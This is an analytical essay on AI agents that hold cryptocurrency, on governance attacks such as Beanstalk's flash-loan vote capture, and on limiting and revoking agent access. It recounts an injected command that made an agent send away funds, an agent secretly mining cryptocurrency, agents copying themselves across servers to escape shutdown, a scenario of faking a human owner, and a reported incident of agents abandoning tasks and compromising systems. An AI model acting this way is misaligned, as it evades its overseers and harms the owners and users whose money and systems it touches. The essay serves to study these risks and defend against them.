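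An attacker may not need to steal an agent's key if the agent can be made to use it for them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an attack on AIxbt, an agent with its own cryptocurrency, in which an injected command made it send away about $100,000. The paper also describes an accident in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Neither agent seems to have lost control of its key, so checking the signatures would not have revealed a problem. A limit of $500 per payment would have prevented nearly all of either loss.

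### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

Beanstalk, a project whose coin was meant to stay worth about one dollar, shows how a contract can grant authority on the basis of borrowed money. People who deposited assets in its contracts received votes on how those contracts worked. Most proposals took effect only after voting closed, but there was an emergency procedure. According to *Hack Analysis*, gmhacker.eth's account for the security company Immunefi, anyone could execute an open proposal that was at least a day old if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

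On April 16, 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to the Beanstalk project, one to transfer its funds to the attacker and the other to send $250,000 worth of its coins to Ukraine's donation address. The next day, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion using flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. Beanstalk gave new deposits voting power immediately, so depositing the borrowed money gave the attacker about 80% of the votes, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). The attacker passed the proposals, took the funds and repaid the loans in the same transaction. Fortune (2022) reported that emptying the account took 13 seconds.

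Estimates of the theft differ in what they include. The widely quoted figure of $182 million is the total damage. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), an account by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, says the attacker stole about $77 million in users' assets other than Beanstalk's own coins. The statement that Fortune quoted put it at $76 million. Most of the rest seems to have been Beanstalk's coins, which the team destroyed before the attacker could use them. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) puts the attacker's profit at over $180 million, but this figure is probably the total damage.

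The attack did not depend on AI, but it matters for any rule that gives access to whoever holds enough tokens. The contract correctly verified that an address controlled more than two-thirds of the votes, but it had no data on whether they came from years of investment or a loan that would end moments later. No identifiable group of people had decided to give away the money. An agent could use the same kind of loan to meet the accounting service's requirement of 1,000 membership tokens if the service counted tokens acquired in the same transaction.

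Beanstalk's ordinary procedure would have prevented this, because depositors could no longer vote once a proposal had closed and a flash loan can't last that long. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* recommends giving more weight to tokens held for longer. The accounting service could require agents to hold their tokens for 30 days. That would exclude flash loans, but an attacker could still buy the tokens and wait.

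Buying control can be profitable even at the market price. Many blockchain projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose token holders vote on the use of a shared treasury. If a DAO has $10 million in its treasury and a majority of the voting tokens costs $4 million, a buyer could take over and transfer the treasury to itself. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, warns that existing large holders can form such a majority together, and that this becomes more attractive as the treasury grows relative to the value of the voting tokens. If every holder received a proportional share of the treasury, the survey would not count this as an attack.

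Limiting the votes of each address would not help much. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* describes a large holder known as Humpy who used several addresses to vote at Balancer, a trading project. Researchers linked the addresses by checking which ones had opposed a proposal that hurt Humpy's interests.

After the attack, Beanstalk's developers replaced the voting contract with a wallet whose transactions several community members had to approve. This made identifiable keyholders responsible for decisions that the contract had executed automatically.

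### Faulty code and unverifiable facts

Whether Beanstalk's code was faulty is debatable, because the contract followed its rule exactly but the rule was a bad one. The Paypers quotes the project's leaders admitting that they had not used a vote-counting method that could resist flash loans. The security firm Omniscia had audited the contracts, but said its audit came before the change that introduced the weakness. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed the firm's account. Either way, users could not rely on an audit without knowing which version of the code it covered.

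Errors in a contract's settings can be as expensive as errors in its code. Xia and colleagues cite a loss of $1.78 million at the lending project Moonwell after somebody misconfigured an oracle, a service that supplies a contract with outside information such as prices. A record of a related code change listed an AI tool as co-author, but Moonwell did not blame AI-generated code after its own investigation. The standards that agents would use on Ethereum are also immature. Only two of the 13 in the survey that deal directly with AI agents were final, though developers sometimes deploy standards before they are finalized.

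A contract needs an oracle because it cannot observe anything outside its blockchain. Suppose a supplier bills the invoice firm for 60 boxes of paper. A contract can check that the supplier is on the approved list, that the bill is below $500 and that the firm has enough money, but it can't check how many boxes are in the storeroom. Somebody has to count them and report the number, so the payment is only as reliable as that report.

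A contract can detect some lies by comparing signed claims. If the supplier signed a shipping record for 40 boxes and later signed another for 60 boxes in the same shipment, Cochinescu's system could use the two signatures as proof of a contradiction and take the supplier's deposit. If the delivery company reported 40 boxes and the supplier reported 60, the system would flag the conflict but take nobody's deposit, because it could not establish who was lying. If the supplier falsely claimed 60 every time, the system would find no contradiction, and Cochinescu acknowledges that it cannot catch consistent liars.

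The same limit applies to an agent's purpose. A contract can reliably check that an agent has staked $16,700 before it reads a ledger, but not whether it is reading the ledger to reconcile invoices or to sell the supplier prices. The deposit may discourage the agent from selling them, but someone still has to notice if it does so anyway.

### Agents with their own cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates "categorically new" ways for AI to cause harm. They start with banks, which identify their customers and can refuse, freeze and sometimes reverse payments. On a blockchain, an agent can generally transact without such an institution, under an address that isn't linked to a real name, and using contracts that usually cannot be changed.

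They illustrate the danger with an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Marino and Juels identify three problems:

- *Autonomy*: nobody may be able to stop the contract or return the victims' money, and the scheme can continue after somebody has shut down the agent.
- *Anonymity*: investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to the agent, or even to establish that an agent created it.
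- *Automaticity*: the agent can recruit helpers who would not otherwise trust it, because a contract guarantees payment once they meet its conditions.

The scheme is hypothetical. Marino and Juels cite the most relevant precedent, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers there discovered that an agent under development had opened hidden network connections and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. This suggests that an agent may seek money its owner never meant it to have, though it doesn't show that an agent can run a lasting fraud.

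Marino and Juels also raise objections to their own position. To convert cryptocurrency into dollars, an agent may have to use an exchange that identifies its customers. The companies behind some stablecoins, which are coins tied to the value of a currency, can freeze them. Transactions are public, which can help investigators, and Ethereum's participants have reversed transactions at least once. Marino and Juels reply that an agent could use a lax exchange or a service that disguises where money came from. That seems right, but the size of the risk then depends on how well particular exchanges and coin issuers do their jobs.

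Another objection is that agents would only be committing familiar blockchain crimes, since people already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate at a greater scale, make mistakes, and acquire money as a step towards some other goal. These differences could make the harm much larger, but it isn't obvious that they make it a new category of harm. For access rights, it matters more that a court can punish a human fraudster who holds a key, whereas the owner of an agent that holds one may not know what it has done.

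Some of the proposed safeguards would involve people in transactions again. A wallet could require a signature from a human or a more trusted agent, and a stablecoin issuer could ask for proof of human approval when a payment looked unusual. The accounting service's membership rule has no such requirement, so an agent that stole 1,000 tokens would pass the check as easily as one whose owner had bought them.

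## How the human signature could disappear from an agent economy

An agent economy could lose its human principals without anyone deciding to remove them. The invoice firm's owner might give up control in small steps, each for a sensible reason. She would begin by approving each payment and then sign a standing budget. Later the agent would hire other agents and cover its costs from its own earnings. If she then died or lost the key to its wallet, the agent would go on spending money under instructions nobody could change.

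### From single approvals to a standing budget

A person can approve each purchase with only a screen that shows what she is buying and a merchant that accepts the order. Companies already offer this through protocols such as OpenAI and Stripe's ACP, which lets users buy from merchants during a conversation with an AI assistant, as Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs.

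A standing budget lets the agent pay matching invoices without asking her again. AP2's open mandates provide such a budget, and banks and merchants check its limits. An ordinary blockchain wallet has no such limits, so anyone with its private key can spend the whole balance. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved payees, emergency revocation and a threshold above which a person must approve payments. Code in or near the wallet can enforce these rules but can't easily judge whether an approved supplier is a sensible choice today, so the paper leaves such judgements to systems outside the blockchain, which can refer doubtful cases to a person.

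People have already given agents budgets of this kind. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ether, Ethereum's currency, for 21 days, with a total volume of about $20 million. Users adjusted settings and wrote strategies in plain language, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. Each agent averaged about four blockchain actions a day, which a patient user could have approved by hand. But the system ran each agent's model about a hundred times a day to decide what to do, and few users could have kept up with that.

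### Agents that hire agents

The invoice agent could spend part of its budget on another agent that reads scanned documents. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes how this might work without the two agents trusting each other. The hiring agent deposits the fee in a smart contract, the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays. This suits calculations that a program can verify. It would be much less useful for a smudged invoice, because no such proof can show that the agent read the amount correctly.

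The owner has consented to the budget and perhaps to subcontracting, but not to the particular agent hired. Agents could also make bargains that she never hears about. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives up the booking in return for virtual currency, which it spends on another of its user's requests. The user might benefit, but unless her assistant asked first, it made the trade based on its own estimate of how much she wanted the accommodation.

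Agents do buy services today, though the sellers are often ordinary companies. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the sector, mentions agents paying for web scraping at one cent per query, browser sessions and generated images. Agents hiring one another are harder to find. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, describes data dominated by ordinary wallets, with little visible interaction between agents. One participant points out that agents may be working together off the blockchain, where the analysis could not detect them.

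### Agents that live on their earnings

An owner can normally stop an agent by no longer paying its bills. She loses that power if clients pay the agent directly and it controls the wallet. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent economically self-sustained if its expected revenue covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

$R$ is revenue over some period, and $C$ is the combined cost of running the model, using tools, renting servers, paying blockchain fees and redoing failed work. One system reportedly runs for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, an invoice agent working around the clock would need $168 a week. Three $70 jobs would bring in $210, leaving $42 for all other costs, and a single client who didn't pay would put the agent into deficit.

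There is little evidence that agents can keep this up. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a lot since then, so that figure probably understates what they could sell today. But an agent can finish a task and still lose money on it, and Qu and colleagues find a lack of benchmarks that measure revenue and running costs together.

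An agent with its own money still depends on whoever runs its server. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes automation from autonomy because a wallet lets an agent trade without anyone's approval, but the operator can still switch off the server. Qu and colleagues write that an agent would have to rent servers from several providers and start new copies of itself faster than people shut them down to escape this control.

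Developers may not want to give their agents full independence. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing an agent's income among the developer and any copies the agent makes. Each copy could keep everything it earned, all of them could share one wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer part of its surplus. They expect the last two, which pay the developer, to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could also slow the agents down by withdrawing money. If each copy paid part of its surplus, the developer would profit from the agents without necessarily supervising them.

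Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is probably the closest deployed example. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that Spore.fun's agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. Some survived and others died out. The blockchain Spore.fun runs on uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor where an agent can generate a private key that even its developer can't extract. Still, raising money from people who hope a token will rise in price may not last as long as earning it through work that clients need.

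### When the owner is gone

The final change needs no new technology. It happens when an owner dies or loses her keys, or when the members of a decentralised organisation stop voting. AP2's mandate for the invoice firm would expire on 30 November whether or not the owner was alive, but a private key has no expiry date, so the blockchain would go on accepting the agent's signature.

Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", after domesticated animals that have returned to the wild. At first, a feral invoice agent would behave exactly as before. Over time, it would replace its obsolete model and its memory would fill with new experiences, with nobody correcting its mistakes. Any behaviour that brought in money would persist. Eventually, the owner's original instructions might no longer describe what the agent did. If it ran out of money it would stop, but anyone could revive it years later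 by sending it some.

The paper is speculative design, which uses fiction to explore possible futures, and the owner's death is part of the fiction. The drift seems plausible, but the revival requires both a blockchain that keeps records forever and somebody running the agent's model, or one that could replace it, on a real computer.

An agent could also keep a human owner on record after no human controls it. Hu and Fangting imagine an Ethereum rule from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In their scenario, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names one of its own wallets as the heir, so the registry shows a verified human owner who does not exist.

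### Designed and accidental economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, the Google DeepMind proposal for auctions with equal budgets, Tomašev and colleagues also classify agent economies in two ways. The first is whether people designed the economy deliberately or it emerged as many people adopted agents. The second is how permeable it is, meaning how much events inside it affect the human economy and the reverse. A test market with play money is deliberate and nearly impermeable. If thousands of firms each gave an agent a bank account and the agents began trading, the result would be emergent and highly permeable. Tomašev and colleagues expect something like this unless people act to prevent it.

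Permeability matters because a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. They suggest that a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, could partly insulate the human economy. But no single company controls permeability. If the invoice firm kept its agent inside a closed market while its competitors' agents traded freely, the firm would be inconvenienced and the economy would be almost as exposed.

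Most economic research on agents assumes that each one works for somebody. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as acting "on behalf of human principals". Its title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist partly because doing business through markets is costly. Agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and writing contracts, but they could also flood markets with requests or help sellers obscure their prices. Users would decide how much quality of judgement to give up for less effort. Economists also debate whether a consumer's agent will be able to deal with any business or only with those on one company's platform, but in either case the agent acts for a consumer.

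*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) examines how loose the connection between a user and an agent's actions can become. An instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website leaves nearly every decision to the agent. Even an agent that only shops will sometimes misjudge what its user wants. These mistakes largely cancel out across a market if they are independent and each consumer is small. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

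This research is harder to apply to agents that work for nobody. Economists usually judge a market by how well it serves people, so they can count it as a failure if an agent buys its user the wrong shoes. If an agent works for nobody and buys computing time to keep itself running, there is no user whose satisfaction they could measure.

### The arguments over removing the principal

Xu wants agents to become economic peers of humans, with identities, wallets and reputations that do not depend on a sponsor. One of Xu's arguments is that agents may buy millions of services for a tenth of a cent each, which a card processor's minimum fee of about 30 cents would make impossible. Human approval would cost even more. Xu also argues that an agent will remain a tool as long as it needs a person to open its accounts.

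The argument about scale is a good reason not to approve each payment, but it doesn't show that agents should have no principal. An owner can sign one $50 budget that covers 50,000 payments of a tenth of a cent. *AESP* (2026) implements a protocol in which agents pay at machine speed within limits set by a person. Xu also writes that machines have no motivation of their own and must get their goals from outside. If so, it is unclear whose purposes an agent without a sponsor would serve.

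*The Principal-Agent Problem Without Principals*, from the Institute for Autonomous Companies, addresses that difficulty by suggesting that a company's software rules, its founding mission or its token holders could take the principal's place, or that nothing would. But rules can be too rigid, a mission can become outdated, and somebody can capture a vote, as the Beanstalk attacker did. The Institute worries most about companies that pursue a measurable substitute for their real purpose. For example, an autonomous invoice company that rewarded its agents for the number of invoices they paid would give them a reason to pay duplicates. A human owner could notice and change the target, but an autonomous company would have to detect the problem itself.

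In *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026), Sunehag, a Google DeepMind researcher, argues for keeping people in charge. Agents could do extensive work and direct other agents within a mandate their user has approved. They would refer any commitment beyond that mandate to the user, even if another agent asked them to accept it. For example, an agent handling invoices could split 200 of them among four assistants but could not sign a year's contract with one of those assistants without the user's approval.

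Part of Sunehag's case concerns the cost of coordination. In one of his examples, a single program that knows two binary digits reports whether they differ in five operations. Two programs that each know one digit need 13 operations if they have fixed roles and 18 if they don't. Finding the right roles can cost much more. If each of $n$ workers suits exactly one of $n$ jobs, and only trials can reveal which, it can take

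$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

trials to match them all. That is 45 trials for ten workers and 4,950 for a hundred, and replacing several workers means repeating some of them. Sunehag also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that four agents used about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same score on a security benchmark, and sixteen agents about four times as many. The larger groups may still have finished sooner.

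This overhead is a weaker objection to agent markets than it may seem. Sunehag acknowledges that a person who directs agents also has to assign and check their work. Markets can be worth having even when they use more computation, because no central program has every firm's private data.

Sunehag's concern about goals seems more serious. Agents that coordinate may develop shared commitments that no user gave them, including a commitment to keep the group going. His example is an incident that OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026. Agents in separate runs used shared files as message boards, abandoned their assigned tasks for collective projects, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were training runs and security tests, and some agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, so the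 incident doesn't show how agents in an ordinary market would behave. But it suggests that agents can abandon their principals' instructions well before they have money of their own.

### What payment counts show

People who think an independent agent economy has already arrived often point to x402, a protocol for paying over the web. When a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the blockchain fee.

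Estimates of x402's size differ widely. Besides Hodge's, the main counts are in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Three blockchains, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
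| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Visa | Adjusted volume since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | Base | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.05 |

For the same 30 days, a16z crypto found published figures of both $24 million and about $3 million. Activity has also been unstable. BeInCrypto reported that payments fell from about 731,000 a day in December 2025 to about 57,000 a day in February 2026.

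Many of the payments are not purchases from an independent seller. Ling and colleagues traced the payments on Base and classified 21.2% as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Those might be a legitimate company's internal transfers, but they aren't evidence that anyone outside the group has adopted the protocol. The remaining 15% went to recipients with no known link to the payer.

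By value, at most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's main catalogue, so the true amount of independent trade could be almost anywhere in between. Inflating the count is cheap because the facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

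The share of artificial payments may have fallen from around 90% early on to the 20% range, according to Four Pillars, which cites the data company Artemis. These figures are hard to compare with those from Ling and colleagues, which pool nine months and separate fictitious payments from internal ones.

A real purchase may still come from an ordinary script rather than an agent. Hodge excluded payments that looked like self-dealing or bulk transfers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests for behaviour typical of agents. The loose test counted payers that made small payments of varying size, and they accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $1.9 million. The strict test also required payers to continue for months and either to register as agents or to pay several sellers, which reduced the share to 0.6%, or roughly $150,000.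 Both tests would miss an agent that repeatedly bought one service at a fixed price, so even the higher figure could be too low.

None of these studies measures how many agents have no human operator. Ling and colleagues' evidence suggests that much of the traffic does have human operators, because they found groups of wallets arranged around operators who recycled their own money and switched whole campaigns on and off. Hodge puts the agents' spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Even if all of it went to other agents, it would cover the running costs of only seven to fifteen of them at a dollar an hour each. Agents may earn more through trading or selling tokens, but x402 is weak evidence of a self-supporting population. In their survey, Xia and colleagues place self-funding agents in one of the least-studied areas of research.

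### What still holds agents back

Banks are the most obvious obstacle because they require identification that an agent can't get. A company can open an account for the agent, but as Xu notes, the agent then depends on the company's human directors or beneficiaries. Cryptocurrency avoids banks but not all intermediaries. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402's value moved in USDC, a dollar stablecoin whose issuer can freeze coins.

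Agents also lack legal status. An agent can't sue a client who refuses to pay, although a smart contract can hold the fee in advance. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways the law could handle agents. Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an accountable person or organisation, which would bring back a human sponsor. They could instead treat agents as legal persons, as they do corporations, if courts could seize the agents' assets.

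An agent has to pay for hosting. It may be able to pay without a bank card, since Qu and colleagues list model services and some emerging cloud services that accept cryptocurrency. But it still needs a company or a network of computer owners willing to run it, and a provider can close its account however much is in its wallet. Many platforms also tie accounts to a verified identity, and an agent that loses its account on a freelance site may lose its clients too.

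Finally, the owners of resources an agent tries to use can refuse to deal with it. Hu and Fangting compare this to controlling an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. Websites can remove a feral agent from their listings, and oracles can refuse to supply it with data. The agent could keep its wallet and go on buying web searches at a cent each. But it couldn't pay a bill from the invoice firm's bank account or read the firm's ledger unless whoever controlled them had agreed to admit any agent with enough tokens or a high enough score.

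## Limiting and withdrawing access when no person granted it

If the invoice firm's owner finds that her agent has paid a fraudulent bill, she can revoke its mandate and end its access before the expiry date. Her spending limits will already have reduced the loss. An agent that got its access from an auction, a score or a token balance may have no signer who can set limits or revoke access. Its limits then depend on whoever wrote the access rule, and only someone who can change or override that rule can end its access.

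### How a signer limits and ends access

The simplest way to limit access is to make it expire quickly. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes, so that an agent has to keep requesting new ones. Once the owner revokes the agent's authority, its next request fails. But a fast program can do a lot in five minutes, so South's whitepaper recommends also limiting the number of operations. If a credential allows only three payments of up to $500, the agent can't spend more than $1,500 with it, however late the revocation arrives.

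A bank can also check the whole chain of grants for revocations before it pays, though each link adds a little time. Verifying tokens offline would save that time, but Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" in that case, because the bank would have no way to learn that a grant had been revoked.

Alternatively, services can notify one another of security events in near real time, using the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standard. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware and destroys them when the user's login provider sends such a notice. An administrator can also revoke the agent's credential, and so can the system if it finds a gap in the agent's record of its actions.

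An owner who has died can't revoke anything, so some credentials expire unless somebody renews them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their authority after a short "zombie window". If the owner herself had to send the first proof in the chain, say once a month, her agents would lose their authority soon after she died.

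### Cancelling one delegation among several

Suppose the firm's owner has appointed a reconciliation agent and a tax agent, and both use the same scanning agent. The scanning agent passes handwritten invoices to a specialist at another company. If the owner ends the reconciliation agent's arrangement with the scanning agent, the scanning agent should still be able to work for the tax agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. They treat delegations as a graph $G$, in which each link runs from an agent or person to an agent that received authority from them. An agent has authority as long as at least one path of valid links connects it to a root that the bank already trusts. If someone revokes link $e$, the agents that should lose their authority are

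$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

where $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents with such a path. $T$ therefore contains the agents that had a path before the revocation and have none after it. In the example it is empty, because the path through the tax agent remains. Each link carries a signature, so a bank can check the result without consulting a central service, provided that it has received the latest revocations.

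Simpler rules can remove too much access or too little. Revoking everything below the cancelled link would cut off the scanning agent and the specialist, disrupting the tax work. Revoking only agents within the firm's own systems could leave the specialist with access after its last valid path was gone. When Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 single revocations from test workflows, the first rule gave the intended result in 35.7% of them and the second in 49.0%. VERA's rule gave it every time, but this follows from how the researchers defined the intended result. They also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often these errors occur in practice.

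Revoking two links at once needs particular care. If the owner cuts the scanning agent off from both agents that use it, it should lose its access. But software that considered each revocation separately would leave that access in place, because each time the other path would still be valid. In random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases Liu and colleagues sampled.

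VERA assumes that one valid path of delegations is enough to authorize an agent, so a firm that requires two managers to approve an agent would need a different rule. VERA also works only when there are delegations to cancel. A high reputation score or a token balance adds no link to the delegation graph, because nobody has delegated anything.

### Revocations that do not stop the work

Even with a signed mandate, an owner can easily believe she has stopped an agent when she hasn't. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and confirms its program has exited. The operation still goes ahead because the agent had already placed it in another company's queue.

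Their remedy gives each root's authority a version number. Revoking that authority raises the number, and every service that could complete an operation must then refuse work carrying the old number. In simulated tests, late operations failed when the service enforced the change, but went through when the system only cancelled the task, or when it raised the number and the service did not enforce it. If a service cannot confirm that it has enforced the change, Zhu and Wang classify the result as indeterminate. The scanning agent could continue a shared job only if the tax agent's authority covered it and the system recorded the switch. Without these conditions, it could finish the reconciliation agent's work under the tax agent's authority.

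A revocation can also fail to reach the services that enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways, servers that check an agent's calls before passing them to its tools. Two relays each forwarded revocations to four of the gateways. When the researchers blocked one relay's connection to its gateways, that relay still accepted the revocation, stored it and reported success. Its gateways let through 112 of 225 calls that should have failed. The researchers had decided in advance which calls went through which gateway, so this proportion does not indicate how common such failures are.

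In one test, an agent chose its own actions. When the connections worked, it attempted 31 more calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. When the connections were faulty, the gateways allowed 344 calls, 145 of which changed files or databases. An owner should therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway confirms it is blocking the agent and nobody observes any further effects.

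### Cancelling an auction award

If the owner auctions the invoice job, the market's operator issues the winner's credential, so the operator is the one who has to revoke it. If the operator refuses or is slow, the owner can withdraw her own mandate to the operator. That would end the winner's access, but also the access of any other agent working under the same mandate. If she does nothing, the credential lasts until it expires.

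None of this prevents the agent from winning the next auction. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, holds repeated auctions for an "express lane" for transactions, so control of the lane can change each round. Yet three companies won 99.74% of the rounds in the year to April 2026, according to *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025). They may have had more money or better bidding strategies, but their success shows that regular expiry doesn't keep out a determined bidder. To keep out a dishonest agent, the invoice market would have to ban it, and the ban would fail if the agent could easily register under a new identity.

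If an agent posted the task with its own money, there may be no human customer to cancel the award. The operator could still cancel it, but would first need a reason to look into a job that both parties wanted to continue.

### Waiting for a score to fall

Suppose an accounting service admits any agent with a score above 90, and the dishonest agent has 400 ratings averaging 97. The invoice firm gives it a zero. The agent's average falls to about 96.8, and it keeps its access. It would take 32 zeros to bring the average below 90. If the agent worked for ten clients a day and each gave it a zero that evening, the service would still admit it for three more days.

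The firm also can't control which access a falling score removes. It wants to stop the agent from paying its bills, but it can't use a rating to let the agent keep reading the ledger, or to limit the loss of access to its own account. Once the score falls below 90, the agent loses access to every client's ledger at the service, including those of clients it served well. Other services that count different ratings may continue to admit it.

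In an emergency, the accounting service would do better to block the agent directly. That would be fast and precise, but would require an administrator with the power to make an exception to the rule.

### Freezing, voting and upgrading

If access depends on a token balance, the agent stays eligible as long as it has enough tokens. To withdraw that access, someone has to freeze the tokens, change the contract's rule or override the contract.

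A company that controls a token can freeze it quickly. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) cites TRM Labs' estimate that two issuers of dollar stablecoins froze about $2.4 billion of the stolen funds within roughly the first hour. But the thieves had moved most of the money in about 20 minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*, they still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

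Some networks have an emergency council. In April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. Two days later, Arbitrum's Security Council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attackers' reach, according to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 members voted for the freeze after hours of debate, and that critics questioned whether a network with such a council could call itself decentralised.

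Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the council intervened again after the Binance theft, using a contract upgrade to redirect some of the funds. Token holders had to vote to release those funds to Binance, and the vote reached its quorum only in December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). If a council froze an honest agent's funds by mistake, the agent could face a similar wait.

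Ethereum has no built-in way to maintain a contract after its release, as *UPC Sentinel* (2025) explains, so developers have invented their own. In a common design, users call a permanent contract, which forwards their requests to a second contract that contains the rules. An administrator upgrades the system by pointing the permanent contract to one with new rules. The accounting service could use an upgrade to exclude the dishonest agent's address, but the agent might already have sent its tokens to a new one. Raising the minimum balance instead would exclude honest agents too. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) warns that if an upgrade removes a function on which other contracts rely, those that nobody can change become permanently unusable.

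How fast an upgrade takes effect depends on who controls it. If one ordinary account owns the contract, its holder can change it immediately. Other contracts enforce a minimum delay, though sometimes a guardian can act sooner. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) includes these arrangements in a checklist for bridges, which move assets between blockchains. Outsiders can't always find out who controls upgrades. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* examined 42,057 upgradeable contracts that followed a common standard and found that the field for the administrator's address was empty in 19,619 of them.

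If a contract has no administrator and its rules do not allow changes, nobody can revoke access through it. The accounting service could still refuse to open its clients' ledgers, but the agent could keep withdrawing money held in the contract until the money ran out or the agent reached a limit the developers had set at the start.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the dishonest agent makes two payments of $500 a minute. A token may remain usable until it expires, and a service may learn of the revocation late. Liu and colleagues suggest in *VERA* that a system should plan for both delays together. If the agent makes $v$ payments a minute of $a$ dollars each, the amount it can spend after the owner decides to stop it is

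$$L = a\,v\,(T + \delta) = 500 \times 2 \times (5 + 5) = \$10{,}000$$

where $T$ is the token's lifetime and $\delta$ is the time the revocation takes to arrive, both in minutes. The table applies the same rate to other ways of ending access. The 48-hour vote is an assumption, since contracts differ in their delays.

| How access ends | Delay | Payments | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't renew a five-minute token | 5 minutes | 10 | $5,000 |
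| A revocation takes five minutes to arrive, and the token lasts five more | 10 minutes | 20 | $10,000 |
| A stablecoin issuer freezes the agent's coins | 1 hour | 120 | $60,000 |
| Token holders vote to change the contract | 48 hours | 5,760 | $2.88 million |
| The agent's score falls below the threshold | 3 days | 8,640 | $4.32 million |

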